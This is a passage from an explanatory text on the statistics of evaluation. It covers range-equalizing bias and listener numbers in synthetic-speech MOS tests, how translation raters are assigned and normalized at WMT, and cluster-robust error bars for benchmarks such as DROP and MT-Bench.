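Cooper and Yamagishi measured this bias by narrowing the range of systems that listeners rated (*Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, 2023). They started from an existing test of 187 systems, including natural speech, and ran four new tests. Each new test kept roughly the better half of the systems in the previous one, according to the original scores. Every listener heard between 176 and 187 clips, and nobody took part in more than one of the new tests.

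| Systems in the test | Listeners | Clips of each system per listener | Ratings per system | Significant differences among the top 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 | 304 | 1 | 304 | 2 |
| 93 | 64 | 2 | 128 | 11 |
| 46 | 64 | 4 | 256 | 17 |
| 23 | 48 | 8 | 384 | 25 |
| 11 | 24 | 16 | 384 | 25 |

In the original test, no clip from the top 11 systems received a score of 1. When listeners heard only those 11 systems, they gave many 1s, and the lowest-ranked system's score fell by 1.28 points. Listeners still chose high scores more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality.

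Luck in the first test can't explain much of the 1.28-point drop. Systems picked for their high scores do tend to score a little lower on a second test, because some of them were lucky in the first. But the original score averaged ratings by 304 people, so if ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, the choice of listeners gives it a standard error of only 0.06.

The counts of significant differences are less reliable. In the smallest test, each system's 384 ratings came from only 24 people. Cooper and Yamagishi used the Mann–Whitney U test, which treats ratings as independent, so listeners' preferences for particular systems may have produced some of the 25 differences.

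A standard error computed within one test can't include range-equalizing bias. Suppose the mix of systems shifts a system's score by an amount c, which varies between tests with variance τ². With k listeners and n ratings in a test, the variance of the system's score is

τ² + (variance between listeners)/k + (residual variance)/n

τ² isn't divided by any sample size, because all the ratings in a test belong to one cluster, so adding listeners reduces only the other terms. τ² also can't be estimated from a single test, which contains only one value of c that shifts everyone's ratings together. Clustering by listener therefore gives a sound error bar for repeating the test with the same systems, but not for a test that includes different ones.

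Comparing systems within one test only partly solves the problem. A shift that affects all systems equally cancels out, but stretching the scale lowers the scores of weaker systems more than those of stronger ones, which can change the gaps between systems even if their order stays the same. Cooper and Yamagishi cite a study that re-rated three systems from 2013 alongside four modern ones. The older systems each lost about a point and kept their order, but the difference between two of them was no longer significant.

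Published scores for the speech synthesizer Tacotron 2 fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Those tests differed in many other ways, so range-equalizing bias is only one possible explanation for the decline.

Training can also create a shared error. *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025) compares three groups of listeners who rated processed audio alongside anchors, which are deliberately degraded versions that help listeners use the scale consistently. One group rated a medium-quality anchor unusually low. The paper suggests that these listeners were good at detecting flaws but new to this kind of test, and that the official training instructions may have biased them. The low ratings stood out only because other groups had rated the same material.

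Researchers can give all listeners a similar range of speech quality. For *A Dataset for Automatic Assessment of TTS Quality in Spanish* (2025), participants heard clips in batches of five that deliberately mixed good and bad speech, and they could compare the clips before rating them. This should make ratings within the dataset more consistent, but it doesn't make them comparable with scores from a test that used a different mix.

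### How many listeners are enough?

The usual advice on sample size came from *Are we using enough listeners?* (Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter, 2015), which reanalysed a competition. It first surveyed papers from Interspeech 2014, a speech research conference. Of 46 studies with preference or mean opinion score (MOS) tests, 28 used 20 listeners or fewer, and 18 of those 28 used 10 or fewer.

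They then took the ratings from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, a speech synthesis competition in which 194 people had judged 11 systems, including natural speech. They repeatedly drew smaller groups of listeners and measured how closely the groups' rankings matched the full ranking. With 30 paid listeners, the correlation exceeded 0.98. They recommended at least 30 listeners and 150 ratings for each MOS, and considerably more for online tests, where volunteers' ratings had been noisier.

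These minimums depend on the systems in the competition, which varied widely in quality and so were fairly easy to rank. The full ranking also included the smaller groups' ratings, which raises the correlation, as Wester and colleagues acknowledge. Thirty listeners may be far too few to separate two good modern systems.

Yasuda and Toda (2023), in *Analysis of mean opinion scores in subjective evaluation of synthetic speech*, calculate that a 95 per cent confidence interval of ±0.1 points requires about 1,000 ratings, and one of ±0.03 about 11,000, even if all ratings are independent. These estimates are pessimistic because they assume that every rating is at one end of the scale or the other. With a standard deviation of 1, the textbook formula gives 384 ratings for ±0.1. A design effect of 8, as in Google's MOS tests, would raise that to about 3,000.

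Large collections of ratings don't necessarily provide this precision, because the ratings are often spread across many systems. Yasuda and Toda analysed a collection with 175 systems and an average of 227 ratings for each, or about 40,000 in total. Systems with similar scores could not be ranked reliably, even assuming the ratings were independent. Developers use such collections to train programs that predict MOS, so errors in the averages can carry over into the predictions.

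### When rank-based tests are valid

Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, advise reviewers to expect papers to report the number of listeners, clips per system and ratings per clip, along with the statistical test, the question put to listeners and the rating scale. These details are often missing. Le Maguer, Lecorvé and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling the replicability of speech synthesis perceptual evaluations*, note that papers frequently omit even the question.

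These numbers give the average workload per listener. In Cooper and Yamagishi's smallest test, 11 systems with 32 clips each and 12 ratings per clip make 4,224 ratings, or 176 for each of the 24 listeners. But the list does not include how unevenly the work was divided or whether every listener heard every system, and both affect the uncertainty.

For MOS, the guidance recommends rank-based tests because the ratings are ordinal, with steps that may be unequal. It names two:

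- The Mann–Whitney U test pools the ratings of two systems, ranks them all and checks whether one system's ratings tend to rank higher.
- The Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes paired differences between the systems, ranks them by size and compares the positive ones with the negative ones.

Neither test assumes a normal distribution, but both assume independence between ratings or pairs. The guidance does not mention dependence among one listener's ratings. It cites Rosenberg and Ramabhadran for the Mann–Whitney test but omits their warning to adjust for rater differences first.

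Suppose 20 listeners each rate two equally good systems on a different set of 30 sentences, with the variances used earlier (0.05 for listeners' preferences between systems, 0.20 for sentences that suit one system better and 0.60 for the residual). A signed-rank test on all 600 differences would give a significant result about 23 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. Ranking the differences does not correct for listeners' preferences, just as shuffling labels did not in the summarization study.

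If the researchers first average each listener's 30 differences, they have 20 independent values, so the signed-rank test is valid. The Mann–Whitney test is suitable when a different group of people rates each system and each person contributes one average. If all listeners hear the same sentences, though, averaging by listener supports a conclusion only about those sentences.

Averaging also sets a minimum number of listeners. Eleven systems make 55 pairs, so a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, requires a p-value below 0.0009. The signed-rank test can't reach that with fewer than 12 listeners, even if all of them prefer the same system.

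Averaging treats the steps of the scale as equal, which advocates of rank-based tests wanted to avoid. Camp and colleagues consider this acceptable, noting that many statisticians dispute the objection to averaging and that the international standard behind MOS recommends confidence intervals. An ordered logit model like Steen and Markert's can account for both the ordinal scale and the dependence, but it takes more work.

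### Simple tests and fuller models

Cooper and colleagues consider appropriately chosen pairwise rank tests sufficient, and there are good practical reasons to use them. Reviewers can check them easily, they require few modelling decisions, and they avoid a common failure of more complex models.

*Absolute Quality Ratings of Speech Enhancement Systems by Listeners of Different Ages* (2026) illustrates that failure. It used a mixed model with random intercepts for listeners and items. The researchers also tried random slopes, which let each listener respond differently to each condition, but dropped them because the fit was singular, meaning there were too few data to estimate so many variances. The test for differences between conditions then had 9,453 degrees of freedom, as if nearly every rating were independent evidence. Averaging each listener's ratings within each condition would have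 accounted for personal preferences without estimating any slopes.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) used a mixed model in place of a simple paired test on 660 ratings and found a difference of 0.115 points between the two models being compared (p = 0.095). The mixed model also had only random intercepts, so it may understate the uncertainty. The paper describes the result as parity, although the confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.25. Cooper and colleagues rightly urge caution about treating two systems as equivalent because a test found no significant difference between them.

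Fuller models are more practical in large studies. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, had 455 listeners compare pairs of clips from six commercial systems, with at most 30 main comparisons each. When a listener hears clip a and then clip b, their model for the choice is

logit P(choose a) = α₀ + α_listener + η_a − η_b

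The α terms capture any tendency to choose the first clip, overall and for that listener. Each clip's strength, η, is the sum of the system's quality and random effects for the voice, the particular clip and that listener's opinion of the system. The two mixed models above left out the last effect, which is the rater-by-system interaction.

The voice effect was large. Each system had eight voices, and when listeners judged which clip sounded more human, the standard deviation between voices of the same system was 0.82 times that between systems (95 per cent interval 0.56 to 1.04). With one voice per system, the choice of voice would therefore account for about 40 per cent of the variance between the systems' scores, however many people listened. With eight voices, the share would fall to about 8 per cent.

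## Machine translation: how to divide the work among raters

Most people can rate synthetic speech, but judging a translation requires someone who knows both languages well. Translation campaigns therefore often have few raters for many systems, and the organisers must decide which raters judge which translations.

WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs a large campaign of this kind. In 2025 its raters judged 18 to 21 systems for each of 16 language pairs, as Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe. For most pairs, one of the "systems" was a human translator. The campaign used two rating methods:

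- In Error Span Annotation (ESA), raters mark each error as minor or major and then give the passage a score from 0 to 100.
- In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), raters mark errors in the same way and also classify them, and a formula turns the errors into a score.

Both methods are slow. Judging by the published rating times, 40 raters shared about 180 hours of work for English to Japanese, and two raters shared about 48 hours for English to Ukrainian.

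### How a lenient rater can reverse a ranking

Suppose two systems each translate the same two texts. System A's translations deserve 85 and 75 points, and system B's deserve 80 and 70, so A is better by 5 points on each text. A lenient rater adds 6 points to every score, and a strict rater subtracts 6. The strict rater also dislikes the informal style of the first text and takes another 12 points off any translation of it.

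| Assignment | A's scores (average) | B's scores (average) | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater judges A, lenient rater judges B | 67, 69 (68) | 86, 76 (81) | B by 13 |
| Each rater judges both systems, but on different texts | 67, 81 (74) | 86, 64 (75) | B by 1 |
| Each rater judges both translations of one text | 67, 81 (74) | 62, 76 (69) | A by 5 |

With the first assignment, the difference in severity between the raters outweighs the difference in quality between the systems. The second assignment balances general severity, because each rater scores each system once, but the extra 12 points come off A's score alone. When the strict rater judges both translations of the first text, the 12 points come off both systems' scores and cancel, which leaves A ahead by 5. Swapping the texts between the raters gives the same result.

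Organisers rarely give all of a system's translations to one rater on purpose. If they assign translations at random, differences in how harshly raters score favour no system on average, but they do add noise. Having the same rater score every system's translation of a given source text would remove that noise, but not the effect of a rater's preference for one system over another.

### Measuring whether a ranking would recur

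Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) compared these ways of assigning work in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They collected nearly 140,000 MQM ratings from professional translators, each for a segment of text that was usually one sentence. Three raters judged every system's translation of each document, so the researchers could simulate smaller studies by choosing which of the three ratings to use.

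| | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Systems, including a human translation | 15 | 13 |
| Documents | 181 | 181 |
| Segments | 1,315 | 2,037 |
| Raters | 7 | 6 |
| Agreement between two raters' rankings on one document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Agreement on all documents they share | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The agreement figures are averages of Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

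Their main measure, stable ranking probability, describes how often a repeated study confirms the original one. For a set of simulated studies with the same design, the researchers take every ordered pair of studies and calculate

SRP = (pairs in which the second study confirms every significant difference in the first) / (all pairs)

The second study confirms a difference if it ranks the same system higher, by any margin. If the first study finds A significantly better than B and C significantly better than D, the second must rank A above B and C above D. If it reverses even one of these orderings, the pair of studies counts as a failure.

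This is a strict standard. Fifteen systems form 105 pairs, and if a study finds significant differences in 60 of them, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of recurring, all 60 will recur only 55 per cent of the time. Riley and colleagues wanted a strict measure because many of their systems differed so much that almost any study would rank them correctly, so ordinary correlations would vary little.

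The measure can also make a design with low power look stable. If a study finds no significant differences, a repetition has nothing to contradict, so every repetition counts as a success. This probably does not explain the main conclusions, since about a dozen other measures, including ordinary correlations, supported them.

Stability here is also measured within the same small pool of raters. If all seven German raters shared an unusual preference for one system, every simulated study would reproduce it.

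### Grouping, workload and repeated ratings

Grouping by source text had the clearest benefit. Having the same rater judge all systems' translations of a document roughly doubled the stable ranking probability for English–German, compared with assigning translations without constraints. Balancing only the number of translations per system also helped a lot, though generally less than grouping. Riley and colleagues strongly recommend grouping, which requires no extra ratings.

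Equal workloads gave more stable rankings for English–German, but very unequal workloads gave more stable rankings for English–Chinese. Riley and colleagues attribute this difference to the agreement figures above. The Chinese raters disagreed about individual documents but largely agreed on the overall ranking, so a study that relied on one rater for a large set of documents reached much the same result whichever rater it used. Splitting the documents among raters added variation from document to document.

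The design of the simulation may also have raised the measured stability of the most unequal studies. The English–Chinese documents came in two halves, each with its own three raters. In the most unequal studies, each half had one rater who judged nearly all of it, so only about nine different studies were possible for a given set of documents. About one repetition in nine would then have been almost a copy of the original.

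Riley and colleagues recommend equal workloads anyway, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce disagreement. The variance formula supports equal workloads. If one of seven raters does 60 per cent of the work and the others share the rest equally, raters' preferences between systems average out only as well as they would with 2.6 equally busy raters. Uneven workloads matter less if the raters' preferences are similar, as they seem to have been for English–Chinese.

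For a fixed number of ratings, one rating per translation gave consistently more stable results than two ratings per translation on half as many documents. Steen and Markert reached the same conclusion for summaries. A second rater can still make the scores of individual translations more accurate. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026), a rater reviews and edits an earlier set of error marks, mainly adding errors that the first pass missed. Because the second rater starts from the first one's marks, the two passes are not independent ratings.

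### Normalizing scores

Researchers can also try to remove severity after collecting the ratings. The usual method converts each score x from rater r into a z-score:

z = (x − rater r's average) / (standard deviation of rater r's scores)

Subtracting each rater's average score corrects for severity, and dividing by the rater's standard deviation stops raters who use a wide range of scores from dominating the result.

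In Riley and colleagues' simulations, z-scores helped most when the design was poor, clearly improving stability when workloads were very unequal or translations were not grouped by source. For English–Chinese, they could make ungrouped studies as stable as grouped ones. With grouping and equal workloads, the gain was often small, as expected from the formula. If a rater judges every system on the same documents, subtracting that rater's average lowers all systems' scores by the same amount, so only dividing by the rater's standard deviation can affect the ranking. For this reason, Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly.

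The method assumes that all raters see translations of similar average quality. In the first assignment in the example above, each rater sees only one system, so subtracting each rater's average gives both systems an average of zero. This removes the difference in quality between the systems along with the difference in severity between the raters.

Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, shows how the same problem can arise in a milder form. A score of 50 becomes a z-score of 0 if the rater's other scores are 25, 50 and 75, 0.39 if they are 0, 25 and 75, and −0.39 if they are 25, 75 and 100. The z-score is the same whether the other scores differ because the raters differ or because one rater happened to see a terrible translation and another an excellent one.

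WMT's official rankings used z-scores at the time. In its older format, raters judged separate sentences, and nearly every batch of about 100 included all systems. From 2019, WMT also used batches of whole documents, which were too small to include every system. Some systems therefore appeared beside strong competitors more often than others did.

Knowles recalculated 46 rankings from 2018 to 2020 after deleting some translations. If z-scores corrected only for differences between raters, deleting one system should not reorder the others. The table shows how many rankings changed order.

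| Deleted translations | Separate sentences (21 rankings) | Whole documents (25 rankings) |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 | 18 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 | 18 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 | 17 |

Many of these changes only swapped neighbouring systems with similar scores, but some affected the published conclusions. Deleting the human translations changed which groups of systems differed significantly in 12 of the 25 document rankings, compared with 1 of the 21 sentence rankings. In the 2020 English–German ranking, Knowles lowered only the scores of the human translations. Depending on the size of the reduction, either of two systems, AFRL and PROMT_NMT, could come out significantly better than the other, even though their own scores were unchanged.

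Part of the instability may come from how WMT stored the data. One of its rating tools recorded each batch as a separate worker, so the average and standard deviation came from a single batch even if the same person had rated several. Pooling each rater's batches would give steadier estimates, but Knowles points out that this would not be enough if raters still saw different mixes of systems.

### Estimating severity from shared items

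Having raters judge some of the same translations provides the information that z-scores lack. Suppose one rater gives system A 70 points and another gives system B 75. If both also score a third translation and the second rater gives it 10 points more, the second rater is probably about 10 points more lenient. Adjusting for this puts A ahead, 70 to 65. A single shared translation is weak evidence, so a real study needs many.

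The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, does this for all raters at once. In the version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied to OpenAI's summaries, the chance that rater j gives output n a score of k rather than k − 1 on criterion i follows

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk

Here θ_n is the quality of the output, δ_i is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and ρ_j is the rater's severity. The thresholds τ_jk describe how the rater uses the scale, for instance whether they avoid the highest and lowest scores. If the right-hand side is 1 for a rater of average severity (ρ_j = 0), the higher of the two scores is 2.7 times as likely as the lower. For a rater with a severity of 1, the two are equally likely.

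The raters scored summaries from 19 sources on four criteria. T5 was the model with the best raw average, but in the adjusted ranking described earlier, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. One of the two had received many of its scores from a severe rater who tended to stay near the middle of the scale.

Rater severity may not fully explain the new order. Most raters judged all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so the study was largely grouped by source, and differences in severity should mostly have cancelled in the raw averages. Fitting each system separately may also distort the comparison. If each fit measures severity relative to the raters who judged that system, the adjustment may not fully correct for a system's unusually harsh raters. The new order may also reflect how raters used the scale, since many scores were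 at the maximum of 7. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their analysis a proof of concept, and it supports checking raters more than it supports replacing the raw ranking.

The model requires raters to judge some of the same translations, which doesn't happen when each translation gets only one rating. Having every rater judge a shared set of translations can provide this overlap and leave the rest of the budget for single ratings.

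### Effects of the previous item

Rater models commonly treat severity as unaffected by the order of the items, as *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether order matters. One of their datasets contained 12 batches of 100 Spanish–English translations. At least 15 crowdsourced raters scored each batch, all in the same order. The researchers converted the scores to z-scores and fitted

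score = β₀ + β₁ × (previous score) + β₂ × (average score from all good raters) + error

The average serves as a proxy for the translation's true quality. If raters judged each translation without being influenced by the previous score, β₁ would be zero. It was 0.030 for good raters, so a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next score by 0.03 standard deviations. For raters whose work had failed the quality checks, it was 0.192. Among the good raters, the effect fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they were still working out how to use the scale at the start.

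Scores thus moved towards the previous score, so a translation tended to score lower after a bad one. In two yes-or-no tasks, the effect went the other way, and careful raters were less likely to repeat their previous answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues also found, in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, that judgments change with the order of the items.

A simpler comparison suggests a larger effect. Translations that followed a high score were rated 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low score, a gap that Mathur and colleagues consider large enough to change a ranking. Averaging the scores of 15 raters reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all of them had seen the translations in the same order.

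The two estimates don't match. The averages of the top and bottom thirds of a normal distribution are about 2.2 standard deviations apart, so a coefficient of 0.03 implies a gap of only about 0.07. The simpler comparison may be too high because it does not adjust for the quality of the current translation, and with only 1,200 positions in the 12 batches, good translations may have followed other good ones by chance. The regression may be too low because the average it uses for true quality comes from raters who saw the same order, so that average contains part of the effect.

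Giving each rater a different random order turns this shared error into separate errors that average out across raters. It does not make any individual score more accurate, which matters when researchers use the scores to train automatic metrics. It also does not remove range-equalizing bias, which depends on the mix of systems, not their order.

Randomization is also limited when raters need context, because a document's sentences have to stay in order. One sentence's score can then influence the next. Riley and colleagues' significance test allows for this dependence by shuffling the system labels of whole documents. In a grouped design, organisers can still vary the order of the systems from document to document.

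### What WMT does now

The 2025 campaign divided the work into tasks of about an hour. Each task went to one rater and included output from several systems, so no system's score depended on a single rater's severity. Every rater also completed the same control task, one of the remedies Knowles had proposed. The shared items make it possible to estimate each rater's severity, but the official ranking averages the raw scores without adjusting for it.

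For the language pairs that used ESA, WMT collected two ratings of every segment, contrary to Riley and colleagues' advice, but it did so partly to help researchers who evaluate automatic metrics.

The number of raters ranged from 2 to 40 for most of these pairs. For English to Czech and Czech to German, the published count is one, although the paper describes a team of linguists, researchers and students. If the team shared an account, nobody can separate its members' habits. WMT tests differences between systems with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which doesn't account for raters' preferences between systems. This omission is most worrying for pairs with very few raters, such as English to Ukrainian.

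WMT (2026) planned a "contrastive" evaluation for 2026, which usually means that raters compare several translations of the same source. It also planned to have people evaluate nearly all submitted systems, using dynamic sampling, instead of first dropping those with low automatic scores. If the sampling assigns better systems to some raters than to others, any later normalization will have the problem that Knowles described.

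The released ratings suggest a move towards more raters and fewer repeated judgments. According to *In the Blind* (2026), 383 raters produced 102,060 annotations in 23 campaigns, and only 19.2 per cent of the combinations of segment and system received more than one rating. The busiest rater supplied 3.8 per cent of all annotations, or nearly 3,900, while an average campaign had about 4,400. If that rater worked on a single language pair of average size, its ranking would depend almost entirely on their preferences.

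## Many scores on the same prompt or passage

Different people's ratings of the same prompt are related because the prompt may be easy, odd or better suited to one system. Automatic tests have the same problem. A reading test may have 16 questions about one passage, and a multilingual test may include one maths question in ten languages, so one difficult passage or question can make a model lose many points.

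Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to calculate error bars for such tests. He applies the formula to automatic scores, but it uses only the scores and a record of which ones belong together, so it works equally well for human ratings.

### The cluster-robust standard error

The formula assumes that different clusters are independent and allows any correlation within them:

SE_clustered = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ]

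SE is the usual standard error, n is the number of scores, s̄ is their average, and s_ic is score i in cluster c. For every ordered pair of different scores in the same cluster, the triple sum adds the product of their deviations from the average. This product is positive when both scores are above average or both are below it, so clusters whose scores tend to fall on the same side of the average raise the standard error. If the products sum to zero, the result equals the usual standard error.

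Suppose a system receives six scores, two on each of three passages, with an average of 3:

| Passage | Scores | Deviations | Sum of deviations | Sum squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 4 | 2, 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | −2, −1 | −3 | 9 |

The six squared deviations add up to 10, so the usual variance of the average is 10/36 and the standard error is 0.53. This divides by n, as Miller's derivation does; dividing by n − 1 gives 0.58. The pairs in passage 1 add 2 × 1 twice, and those in passage 3 add (−2) × (−1) twice, for a total of 8. The clustered variance is therefore (10 + 8)/36, and the standard error is 0.71. Adding up the last column, taking the square root and dividing by n gives the same result faster.

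Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H consist of questions about passages, and MGSM consists of maths questions translated into several languages.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE / usual SE | Rough intraclass correlation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 | about 710 |
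| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 | about 2,890 |

The last two columns are derived from Miller's figures. The design effect is the square of the ratio, and ρ is found by setting the design effect equal to 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of questions per cluster. This formula assumes that all clusters are the same size, so the true correlations are lower if some passages have many more questions than others.

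DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides much less information about a model's average score. Its larger clusters explain only part of this. Even if DROP's clusters were as small as RACE-H's, its correlation of 0.54 would still give a ratio of about 1.5.

### Paired differences

When two systems answer the same questions, Miller recommends subtracting one system's score from the other's on each question and applying the formula to the differences. Suppose a second system, B, scores 3 and 2 on the first passage, 2 and 2 on the second, and 1 and 2 on the third. The first system, A, leads by 2 points on both questions about passage 1, leads by 1 point on both about passage 2, and ties with B on both about passage 3. Its average lead is 1 point.

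| Method | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|
| Clustered, but treating the two averages as unrelated | 0.75 |
| Paired, ignoring passages | 0.33 |
| Paired and clustered | 0.47 |

Pairing cancels out the difficulty that a passage poses for both systems, but the paired standard error still needs clustering because passage 1 suits A particularly well.

Accounting for pairing can shrink the error bar, while accounting for clustering can widen it. In a made-up example from Miller, two models score 75.3 and 78.0 per cent on MGSM. With the usual standard errors of 0.9 points each, the gap of 2.7 points is just significant. With both corrections, the standard error of the gap is 1.7 points, and the gap is no longer significant.

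### Thousands of votes on 80 prompts

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 handwritten prompts for comparing chatbots, with ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Each prompt has a follow-up question. Six models answered all 80, and 58 raters, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers. Each rater judged at least 20 randomly chosen prompts, voting once on the first answers and once on the answers to the follow-up.

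The paper reports about 3,000 votes, while LMSYS (2023), the group that released the data, puts the number at 3,300. The higher count averages about 57 votes per rater and 41 per prompt. Each model appeared in about a third of the votes, or 1,100.

More votes on the same prompts give a better estimate of what people think of the answers to those prompts, but not of how the models would do on other prompts. Suppose a model wins about half its votes, and two votes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2. The 0.2 is invented, and the table leaves out dependence between one rater's votes.

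| Prompts | Votes on the model | Standard error of its win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,100 | 2.8 points |
| 80 | 11,000 | 2.5 points |
| 800 | 1,100 | 1.6 points |

The usual formula would give an error of 1.5 points for the study as it was run. Collecting ten times as many votes on the same prompts would barely reduce the error, while spreading the original votes over ten times as many prompts would nearly halve it.

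Miller's sample-size formula leads to a similar conclusion. His example compares two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5. Each score is the probability that a model assigns to the right answer, so there is no random noise within questions. Detecting a gap of 3 percentage points with 80 per cent power takes about 969 questions. With 80 questions, the formula puts the smallest detectable gap at about 10 points, and adding raters would not reduce it.

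Results for single categories are much less precise, because each category has only ten prompts. Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4's win rate ranged from 49 per cent in reasoning to 77 per cent in science and technology. Even if GPT-4 were equally strong in all eight categories, the win rates in its best and worst categories would differ by more than 20 percentage points on average if the correlation were 0.2.

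Zheng and colleagues collected the votes mainly to check whether GPT-4 could replace human judges. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 85 per cent of first-turn votes, while two humans agreed 81 per cent of the time. The researchers point out that GPT-4's figure is higher, but the gap is less than two standard errors even if all the votes are independent. It is safer to conclude that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, at least for these prompts.

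### Clustering by rater and prompt at once

Clustering by prompt still treats one person's 57 votes as independent, and clustering by rater ignores the shared prompts. Two-way clustering allows for both:

V = V_rater + V_prompt − V_both

V_rater is calculated by summing the deviations of each rater's scores, squaring each rater's total, adding the squares and dividing by n². V_prompt is calculated the same way for prompts, and V_both for groups of scores that share both a rater and a prompt. V_rater and V_prompt both include the pairs of scores within these groups, so the formula subtracts V_both once to avoid counting them twice. If each rater scores each prompt only once, V_both is the usual variance. In MT-Bench, raters voted on both turns of a conversation, so V_both differs from the usual variance.

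For example, in the earlier table, three raters each scored the toxicity of three comments, and the average score was 3. The deviations from that average add up to −3, 0 and 3 for the three raters, so V_rater is 18/81. The sums for the three comments are the same, so V_prompt is also 18/81. The nine squared deviations add up to 12, so V_both is 12/81. The variance of the average is V_rater + V_prompt − V_both = 24/81, which gives a standard error of 0.54, compared with 0.38 if all nine ratings were independent.

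When comparing two systems, the analyst can apply the same formula to the differences between their scores. Unlike a mixed-effects model, the formula doesn't require the analyst to specify random slopes.

The subtraction in two-way clustering can produce a negative variance in small datasets. Hounyo and Lin (2026), in *Bootstrap Inference under General Two-way Clustering*, show that estimates from two-way clustered data can fall into five regimes. In two of them, the estimate is not normally distributed even in large samples, so an interval of 1.96 standard errors can be wrong however much data there is. Hounyo and Lin propose a bootstrap that works in four of the five regimes.

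No clustering formula can correct for an influence that affects all raters and prompts. When a rater in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, the website displayed GPT-4's reasoning and let the rater change the vote. Raters were willing to do so in 34 per cent of these cases. If the released votes include such changes, GPT-4's opinions are a shared source of error throughout the dataset and make humans appear to agree with GPT-4 more than they did before seeing its reasoning.

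### Why few clusters make the error bar too short

The clustered formula measures deviations from the sample average, which the clusters determine. With few clusters, the average lies close to them, so the deviations are too small. With one cluster, the deviations add up to zero and the formula gives a standard error of zero.

A common correction multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters. For the six scores on three passages, this raises the standard error from 0.71 to 0.87, the same value as treating the three passage averages as three data points. With three data points, the threshold is again 4.3 standard errors, as in the emoji study, so the 95 per cent interval is 3 ± 3.7, wider than a five-point scale.

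*Cluster-Robust Inference* describes methods that are usually more reliable than this simple correction, particularly when clusters differ in size:

- The cluster jackknife leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how much the estimate changes. It gives 0.87 for the six scores, because all the clusters are the same size. In simulations it typically produced the most reliable tests, though they were sometimes too cautious.
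- The wild cluster bootstrap creates artificial datasets in which there is no true difference. In its usual form, it randomly flips the signs of all the errors in a cluster together, then checks how often the artificial results are as extreme as the real one. The guide recommends including it in most analyses.

Neither method can make up for having too few clusters. With three clusters, the wild bootstrap has only eight combinations of signs, so it can't produce a p-value small enough to be convincing.

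Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how badly intervals fail when a test's problems come from only a few sources. One benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, creates many variants of each maths problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, varying the number of templates they came from, and counted how often a 95 per cent interval contained the score on the full pool.

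| Templates × variants | True standard error | Usual interval | Bootstrap of whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

Resampling whole clusters (the cluster bootstrap) helped greatly, but ten templates were still too few for reliable intervals. In a second benchmark, with programming tasks from different code repositories, the method's intervals contained the true score 53 per cent of the time with two repositories and never with one.

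Qiu corrects for this by estimating the intraclass correlation from earlier results and multiplying the usual error bar by the square root of the design effect. For ten templates with ten variants each and a correlation of 0.74, the factor is about 2.8. This correction brought coverage to between 93 and 98 per cent on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic designs. A team that regularly runs human evaluations could do the same with its earlier rounds if they included enough clusters. Qiu suggests at least 15 sources for a pilot. The correlation also varies by system, from about 0.01 to 0.07 across the programming systems, so a value from other systems is only a rough guide.

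Another option is a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 right-or-wrong questions. In small tests, intervals from clustered standard errors missed the true score too often, while the Bayesian intervals contained it at close to the intended rate. The comparison left out the jackknife and the wild bootstrap, and it favoured the Bayesian model because the data were simulated under that model's assumptions. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other assumptions about how well models perform, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the standard ones.

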